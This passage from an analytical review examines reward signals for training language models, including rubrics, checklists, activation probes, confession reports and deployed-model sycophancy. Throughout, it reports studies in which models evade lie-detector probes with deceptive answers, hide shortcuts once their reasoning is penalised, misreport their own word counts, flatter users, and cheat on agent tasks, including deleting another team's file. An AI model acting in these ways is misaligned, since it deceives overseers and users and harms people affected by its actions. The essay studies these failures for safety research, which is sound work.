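| AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics based on reference answers raised the score by 12 points compared with overall ratings, and about two-thirds of that gain did not require the reference answers. The model writing the rubrics did not need to be strong either. In a related test, rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote without reference answers led to a score of 31.9%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from helping the judge apply information it already has. The exact weights mattered little. In one test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

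HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them. Gunjal and colleagues found a smaller gain on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Training with rubrics gave up to 7% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than training with overall ratings. None of their comparison runs used a reward model fitted to preferences.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, did include that comparison. They had an AI write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests after looking at responses of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. A larger model scored pairs of responses on each item, with help from small programs for items such as word counts. The researchers then used the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one for DPO. In other runs,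 two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, or the same AI judge without a checklist chose the preferred response:

| What chose the preferred response | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
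| AI judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| AI judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the checklists did best on those. The Skywork reward model did better on the two tests of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too broad. The reward models were also off-the-shelf, and one trained on new human labels for the same requests might have done better.

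Without a checklist, the AI judge made serious errors. When scoring responses to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, it gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it gave them about 95 and 0. But the policy also exploited the checklists. In early experiments, it sometimes described what a response would contain instead of writing one, so the researchers had to add an item to every checklist requiring a direct answer. The checklists were also weak on safety. When one response in a pair was known to be safer, checklist scores favoured it 71% of the time, compared with more than 90% for both reward models.

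Rubrics can also supplement the correctness checks discussed earlier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical arguments that reach the correct answer.

### Are preferences the right target?

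These experiments use rules as a practical way to correct or supplement preference labels. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection, arguing that preferences would be the wrong target even if developers could measure them perfectly.

One reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, which a record of choices leaves out. Two raters might both prefer a blunt review of a poem, one because it is honest and the other because it is cruel. Their labels are identical, but they would want different things from the next answer. People also hold values they cannot always place on one scale. A rater may find one reply kinder and another more candid without thinking either is better overall, yet the rater has to choose one, and a reward model turns that choice into a number. Zhi-Xuan and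 colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs, but consider it unsuitable for a general assistant.

One proposal is to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. On this view, a good assistant, like a good doctor, has duties that don't depend on what a particular user enjoys. This would justify a second training signal even if raters never made mistakes.

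Someone has to choose these standards, and that choice is also a human judgement. Bai and colleagues selected their principles in what they call an ad hoc way and wanted a wider group to develop future ones. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on the rules. Agreement may be difficult. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% mentioned it, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources, some expert opinion and others unpopular views. People also disagreed about whether an AI should have guardrails.

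Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to remove human judgement, though, and judging a rule differs from judging an answer. Someone with no flattering reply in front of them might sincerely endorse the rule that an assistant should correct users' mistakes, and still prefer a flattering reply when they see one. Rules can also include conditions that a single comparison cannot capture, such as the distinction many of the 1,500 respondents drew between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Judging rules separately from answers helps less if developers revise the rules whenever users dislike the results, because users' approval of answers then shapes the rules too.

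### A judge that shares the raters' errors

A written rule is of little use if the AI grader misapplies it. In the earlier example of a user with a false belief, raters' preferences give agreement a reward advantage of 0.5, and training at β = 4 raises agreement from 50% to 88%. A developer could subtract from the reward an AI grader's estimate of the probability that a response endorses a falsehood. If the grader classifies the belief correctly and assigns probabilities of 0.9 to the agreeing answer and 0.1 to the correcting one, agreement falls to 23%. If it makes the same mistake as the user and reverses these probabilities, agreement rises to more than 99%. The same rule therefore adds useful information only when the grader's errors differ from the raters'.

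An AI judge trained on preference labels could inherit the raters' errors. Bai and colleagues used a pretrained model as the judge in one version of their method, but a model trained with RLHF in the version that reasoned step by step. Mu and colleagues used a grader that had learned from demonstrations of helpfulness rather than preference labels. Even a judge without preference training can share raters' errors, because it can pick up common misconceptions from its pretraining text.

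Narrow questions leave less room for this problem. Deciding whether a response contains an apology depends little on taste or knowledge of the subject. The judge still needs to be capable. Mu and colleagues' largest grader correctly judged 94% of the statements that people had checked, and the smallest only 44%. A question such as "is this medical claim accurate?" is just as narrow, but a judge with the same false belief as the raters will get it wrong.

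AI labels might also transmit traits that have nothing to do with the outputs being compared. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write sequences of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, told to love a particular animal. For each prompt, the researchers measured how much this instruction raised the probability the judge gave to each sequence. They labelled the sequence with the largest rise as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They then trained the neutral model on these labels with DPO and asked it in various ways to name its favourite animal. As a check, they trained another copy with the labels reversed.

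| Judge's favourite animal | Change in preference for it | Change with labels reversed | Questions on which the first model favoured it more than the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 52% |

The first two columns of numbers measure change relative to a model trained on a neutral judge's labels. For cats and lions, the judge's preference clearly transferred to the new model, although the training data contained only numbers. For pandas, the final column is close to the 50% expected from chance. A second round of training strengthened the transfer when the model imitated the preferred sequences, but weakened it with DPO.

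The method favoured such transfer far more than ordinary AI feedback does, because the researchers read the judge's internal probabilities directly and used the same small model as judge and student. The effect did not appear when the judge compared two sequences and answered in text, as most AI judges do. In that test, the model trained on the normal labels favoured the target animal more than the model trained on reversed labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With a judge that had acquired the bias through training, the figures rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but the figure for cats was only 2%.

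The judges in this experiment also chose by their own preferences, without a rubric, so it is uncertain whether a judge applying specific criteria would pass on a bias such as sycophancy in the same way. A developer could test this by training two policies on the same outputs and rubric, one with labels from a judge known to be sycophantic and one with labels from a neutral judge, then checking both policies' answers against known correct ones.

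## Experiments that use the model's own activations and self-reports

An AI judge that shares the raters' misconceptions cannot correct them, but the model being trained may contain useful information that never appears in its answers. Each layer of a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and some patterns in them correspond to properties such as whether a claim is true. A model might represent an answer as false or flattering even when a rater can't tell that it is.

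Researchers usually look for such patterns with a probe. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for examples with the property and low for the rest. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues looked for signs of a model abandoning a correct answer for an incorrect one. These signs were easiest to detect in the attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. Probes trained on one set of factual questions also worked on others.

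A probe is trained on examples labelled for whether an answer has a particular fault. These labels differ from preference labels, so a probe counts as a second signal. It works only if the model's activations represent the fault, and they may not if the model has learned the same false belief that the user holds.

### Subtracting a sycophancy score

The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive requires a way to detect agreement. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) built a sycophancy detector from the reward model's activations. These activations may represent flattery even if the reward model's final score is higher for flattering responses.

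The researchers trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples. Some came from opinion surveys, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on these would have penalised all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added film reviews that a user had described as positive or negative, and labelled a response sycophantic only if it repeated the user's mistake. The remaining examples were open-ended questions and comments on poems. The best probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

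The new reward subtracts the probe's score:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward across drafts of the same answer. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 for rewards and 3 for sycophancy scores, λ is 0.25. A flattering draft with a reward of 2 and a sycophancy score of 3 then has an adjusted reward of 1.25. A franker draft with a reward of 1.2 and a sycophancy score of −3 has an adjusted reward of 1.95, so it ranks higher.

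To test the method, they asked a model to comment on poems. The user claimed to like the poem in some prompts, claimed to dislike it in others, and gave no opinion in the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether each stated opinion had made the comments more positive. One model, Starling-LM, gave more positive comments on 70% of the poems the user claimed to like and 7% of those the user claimed to dislike. The difference, 63 percentage points, is the "positivity gap", which would be near zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion.

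The researchers used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 drafts. With UltraRM, a reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences, more drafts widened the positivity gap under the ordinary reward and narrowed it under the adjusted one. With Starling's reward model, trained only on synthetic preferences, more drafts narrowed the gap even under the ordinary reward, and narrowed it further under the adjusted one.

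This is good evidence that a probe can counteract a known bias in a reward model. But choosing among 32 drafts is fairly weak optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most about 2.5. The researchers did not train a policy on the adjusted reward or measure whether the comments remained useful. Their poem examples contrasted comments that matched the user's opinion with neutral ones, so part of the improvement could have come from choosing blander comments.

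### Rewarding a model for correcting its claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes as a central part of the reward in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. Answers in their tests contained about 63 checkable claims each, so checking every claim online would have been expensive. They estimate that rewards from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, whereas the probes cost about $3,800.

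The researchers had Gemini check claims in answers written by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, then used the results to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate the chance that each was false. When a claim looks false, the system prompts the policy in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolved the problem. The reward multiplies this estimate by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma model writes as text, so an unreadable correction gets almost no reward even if the probe rates it highly.

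The full system, which also picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced hallucinations by 58%. The researchers divided the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy made fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolved false claims | 13 |

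An untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so training the policy accounts for much less than the full headline reduction. Without inserted corrections, the trained policy made almost exactly as many claims as before, so it did not improve by becoming vaguer. Its scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, though its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

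Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and measured the final hallucination rate, so errors it made consistently could go unnoticed. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

They also tested whether the activations contained information that Gemma's self-reports did not. They generated 256 possible corrections for each hallucination and chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. This supports the case for using the model's activations, but the probes were trained on Gemini's labels while Gemma was only prompted, so some of the advantage may have come from the labels.

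### When a probe becomes a target

The main objection to all these methods is that a measure may become unreliable once a model is trained to score well on it. A policy could learn to produce activations that the probe misses, or to write text that the probe misclassifies. Prasad and colleagues prevented the first problem during training by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text. They found that the policy learned to make better corrections rather than to fool the probes, but they warn that further optimisation could change this.

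Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested the problem more directly in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app's internal log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

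The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples to detect lies, then used it when labelling the rest. Simulated raters valued the truth at 1, a lie that the probe caught at −1 and a lie that it missed at 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these raters prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The researchers trained policies on the labels with reinforcement learning or DPO and measured how often they lied:

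| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the probe caught | Lies among the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

If the probe catches a fraction t of lies at random, a lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. This is less than the value of a truthful answer whenever the probe catches more than a third of lies. Yet policies trained with reinforcement learning lied in most answers even when the probe caught well over half of the lies in the dataset, because they had learned to tell lies that this probe missed.

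DPO was safer, with lying rates below 25% for realistic probes. It trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy can't try different wordings and learn which ones earn a high reward. Under reinforcement learning with a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough KL penalty brought the lying rate close to zero. When the penalty was weak, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed a template that began "Responding with caution". The penalty worked by keeping the policy close to an honest model, so it would help less if the base policy already tended to deceive.

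The probe was still of some use, because many of the deceptive answers that evaded it scored higher than truthful ones, just below the threshold for a lie. A developer could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but this would also flag more truthful answers. The experiment may also have been a harder test than real training, because its simulated raters always rated an undetected lie above the truth.

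In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a student project at Stanford, Carneiro added a probe's score to the reward and found similar evasion for sycophancy. The score fell by more than one standard deviation during training, but an AI judge found no significant change in how much the model deferred to users. Carneiro tested only one model and one reward weighting, and does not conclude that probe rewards are generally a bad idea.

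The experiments show that probes can reduce a fault that developers already know about and can label. There is less evidence that the improvement survives strong optimisation, because Papadatos and Freedman selected among at most 32 drafts and Prasad and colleagues trained for only 360 steps. Developers also have to find examples of the fault first, and the probe that failed on Wen and colleagues' misleading programs had none.

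### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, so developers can also check those thoughts for misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

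*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a more detailed passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often terms related to cheating appeared in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

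Google's analysis covered a small training run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, discussion of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing it.

The penalty was applied to text, so the result is not direct evidence about probes, which use activations. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut by leaving out a sentence, but hiding it from a probe may be harder if the model needs to represent the shortcut to take it. Still, Cundy and Gleave's results show that policies can learn to evade probes too.

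### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by rewarding a model for admitting what it did wrong. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the report on completeness and accuracy, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

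Separate rewards for the answer and the report matter because a combined reward can discourage the model from admitting to a shortcut. For example, if a shortcut earns a reward of 1 because the grader misses it, and the developer deducts 1 when the model admits to it, the model gets 1 for staying silent and 0 for confessing. With separate rewards, the answer earns 1 either way, and the report earns more for an accurate admission than for a false denial.

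In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted, and labelled the 11-word opening sentence "(12)". In its report, the model then wrote that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's figure combines how often the model misbehaved with how often it then failed to confess. The model therefore confessed to about 91% of violations if it broke its instructions half the time, but only about 56% if it did so a tenth of the time.

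OpenAI also trained a model using a weak AI judge that the model could fool, with the same judge scoring both answers and reports. The judge rated the answers as increasingly accurate while their true accuracy fell. But the reports became more honest, and the model eventually reported nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that describing what happened is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that satisfies the judge. This may not hold for more capable models or longer training, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because it used relatively little data and computation.

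Most missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. Confessions are therefore unlikely to reveal a false belief that the model shares with its raters. They also do not directly improve the answers, because the reward for the answer stays the same.

A developer can still use confessions to find and fix faults in that reward, such as a grader that doesn't check the word counts a model writes beside its sentences. Penalising an answer whenever the model confesses to a violation would be riskier, because confessing would again lower the model's reward. Google's accidental experiment suggests that the model might then learn to stop reporting its shortcuts.

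## Observations of deployed systems

Commercial chatbots learn from many signals at once, and companies often change several of them between versions. Public information about these systems therefore shows the signals' combined effect at full scale, but rarely the effect of each one. In the best-documented case, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it.

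### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

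OpenAI says that GPT-4o's reinforcement learning combined several rewards before an update added another. These rewards covered whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (a public document of rules for its models), and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

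The ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. The same update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment".

Changes that seem harmless can add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that the existing rewards are 0.5 higher for correcting a user's false belief than for agreeing with it, the base policy agrees half the time, and β is 4. The trained model then agrees 12% of the time. If each of three changes shifts the reward by 0.2 toward agreement, any one of them alone raises this rate to 23%. All three together raise it to 60%, because the total reward is now higher for agreeing.

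OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the results were likely to share the new reward's bias. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

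By OpenAI's account, sycophancy grew when another reward lost influence. Critics of training on approval alone can cite this as a case where approval data needed another signal to limit its effect. But the case also shows that adding a signal can make a model worse, even when the signal contains useful information, such as a thumbs-down, which OpenAI notes usually means something went wrong. A new reward reduces the relative influence of every existing one unless the developer adjusts the weights.

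The added reward was itself a form of approval, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of adding unit tests or written rules. OpenAI also does not identify the primary reward. If it was a reward model fitted to paid raters' preference labels, one kind of human approval was limiting the effect of another. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts are especially biased toward agreement. The case would be better evidence for a second signal if the primary reward relied on written rules or accuracy checks.

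As remedies, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

### How often models take the user's side

Sycophancy extended beyond one faulty update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts about personal and social situations. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers calculated the share of responses that endorsed the user's action, counting only those that an AI judge classified as clearly endorsing it or clearly not endorsing it.

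On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of the results for the three kinds of prompt:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which would put it at about 87% if the figure is in percentage points.
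- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the models endorsed the author's action 51% of the time. The researchers chose only posts on which the community had ruled against the author, so the human rate was zero by design.
- On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

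Some disagreement with the Reddit verdicts may be reasonable, because that community has its own norms. Cheng and colleagues found that the result held when they used other baselines, including judgements from paid crowd workers.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States compared replies that supported participants in a conflict with replies that told them they were wrong. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one of these replies. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that gave one kind of reply or the other. Participants rated the supportive replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. They also trusted the supportive models more and often described them as objective or fair.

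The same participants became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Making the replies warmer or more neutral did not significantly change these judgements, so training the model to sound less friendly probably would not solve the problem.

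### What the ratings would teach a model

A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the model for taking the user's side. In the live conversations, the agreeable model's average quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the critical model's on a seven-point scale. The study's confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable model would be higher than one of the critical model about 59% of the time.

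Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59% preference for agreement corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.37. If the base policy takes the user's side half the time, training at β = 4 would raise that share to 81%. This is only an illustration, because participants did not compare two replies directly and nobody trained a model on their ratings.

More ratings of the same kind would not help, but ratings from different people might. The Reddit users who judged the posters to be in the wrong also gave human judgements, but their own conduct was not in question. The study therefore supports changing who rates the answers at least as strongly as it supports adding a second signal. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers look beyond short-term satisfaction to long-term social outcomes, an approach similar to the delayed ratings in *RLHS*.

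The experiments compared support with disapproval and had no neutral option, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. People might rate a balanced answer differently from a flatly critical one. The experiments also recorded what participants said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more agreeable, but they did not test this. The models in their study had also learned from pretraining text and other data, which could have contributed to the behaviour.

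### The rewards that companies disclose

Outsiders can't trace a fault to a particular reward without knowing which rewards a company used and how much each one counted. Companies publish a "system card" with most major models, but these mostly cover test results.

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, but it does not name the rewards or give their weights. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to improvements ranging from its pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because so much changed between the models,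 nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the new grading contributed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training that aims to align the model with the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic also pays crowd workers to help improve its models through "preference selection" and other tasks. The company that introduced Constitutional AI therefore still uses human preferences, but the card's description of training does not explain how Anthropic combines them with the constitution.

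Other sources provide some of the missing information. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives more detail about rewards than the training section of its newer card, and DeepSeek described the stages of R1's training in detail. Google reported that a penalty accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, which shows that at least one of its experimental runs penalised shortcuts.

These disclosures show that leading companies use both human approval and other signals. The training descriptions in the two 2026 cards omit the relative weights, the share of preference labels from people rather than an AI, and the effect of removing any one signal. The weights matter, since OpenAI attributes the GPT-4o failure to a change in the balance between its rewards.

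### Current rates of cheating and sycophancy

Independent testers can measure how models behave without knowing how companies trained them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as tampering with the program that scores the agent, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

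The tracker gives results for the newest OpenAI and Google models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch, gives the others in this table:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
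| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because a model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The large differences are harder to dismiss. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company's general approach to training does not determine how often its models cheat. The models also differ in age and capability, so it is difficult to attribute the gap to the rewards used in training.

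Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. A model might still behave better because it recognises a test, a problem OpenAI acknowledges in its own alignment evaluations. The tracker also covers sycophancy, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. That score is not comparable with the rates Cheng and colleagues found, because the tests differ.

Other evidence suggests that cheating depends heavily on the situation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests of five leading models by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. Average cheating rates could still be low, since a model was counted as cheating even if it cheated only once.

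In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

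Vaid's results show that agents often exploit a check when they know what it covers. They do not show what training on visible tests would teach a model, because these agents had already finished training. This behaviour cannot be attributed to preference labels alone, since an agent could also have learned it from automatic rewards that accepted bad work. InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

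*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% involved overeagerness, 17% destructive actions, 9% sycophancy and 6% reward hacking. Nobody verified the incidents, and the percentages are shares of complaints, not of all uses. Users are also more likely to complain about a deleted file than about flattery, especially if they mistake the flattery for objectivity, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did.

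### The missing comparison

No leading laboratory has published a comparison between one of its deployed models and an otherwise identical model trained with preference labels as the only reward. The widespread use of other signals is therefore evidence that companies find them useful, but it does not show that they are necessary.

The public sees only the models that companies choose to release. If a company trained a model on preference labels alone and it failed internal tests, the failure would probably never become public. A success would probably stay private too if the company later added other signals to save money.

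Faults in released models trained with several signals are just as hard to attribute to preference labels. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The model also made slightly more false factual claims than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall. Raters who prefer confident answers could produce this pattern, but so could a correctness reward that gives nothing for admitting ignorance, as Damani and colleagues' analysis predicts.

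The GPT-4o rollback comes closer to a controlled comparison because OpenAI had two versions of the same model, but they differed in more than the thumbs reward. OpenAI could separate the causes by repeating the April training twice, once with every change except that reward and once with only that reward added, and measuring sycophancy in each version. Replacing the thumbs ratings with the same number of labels from people who had not written the prompts would test whether the problem was approval itself or who gave it.
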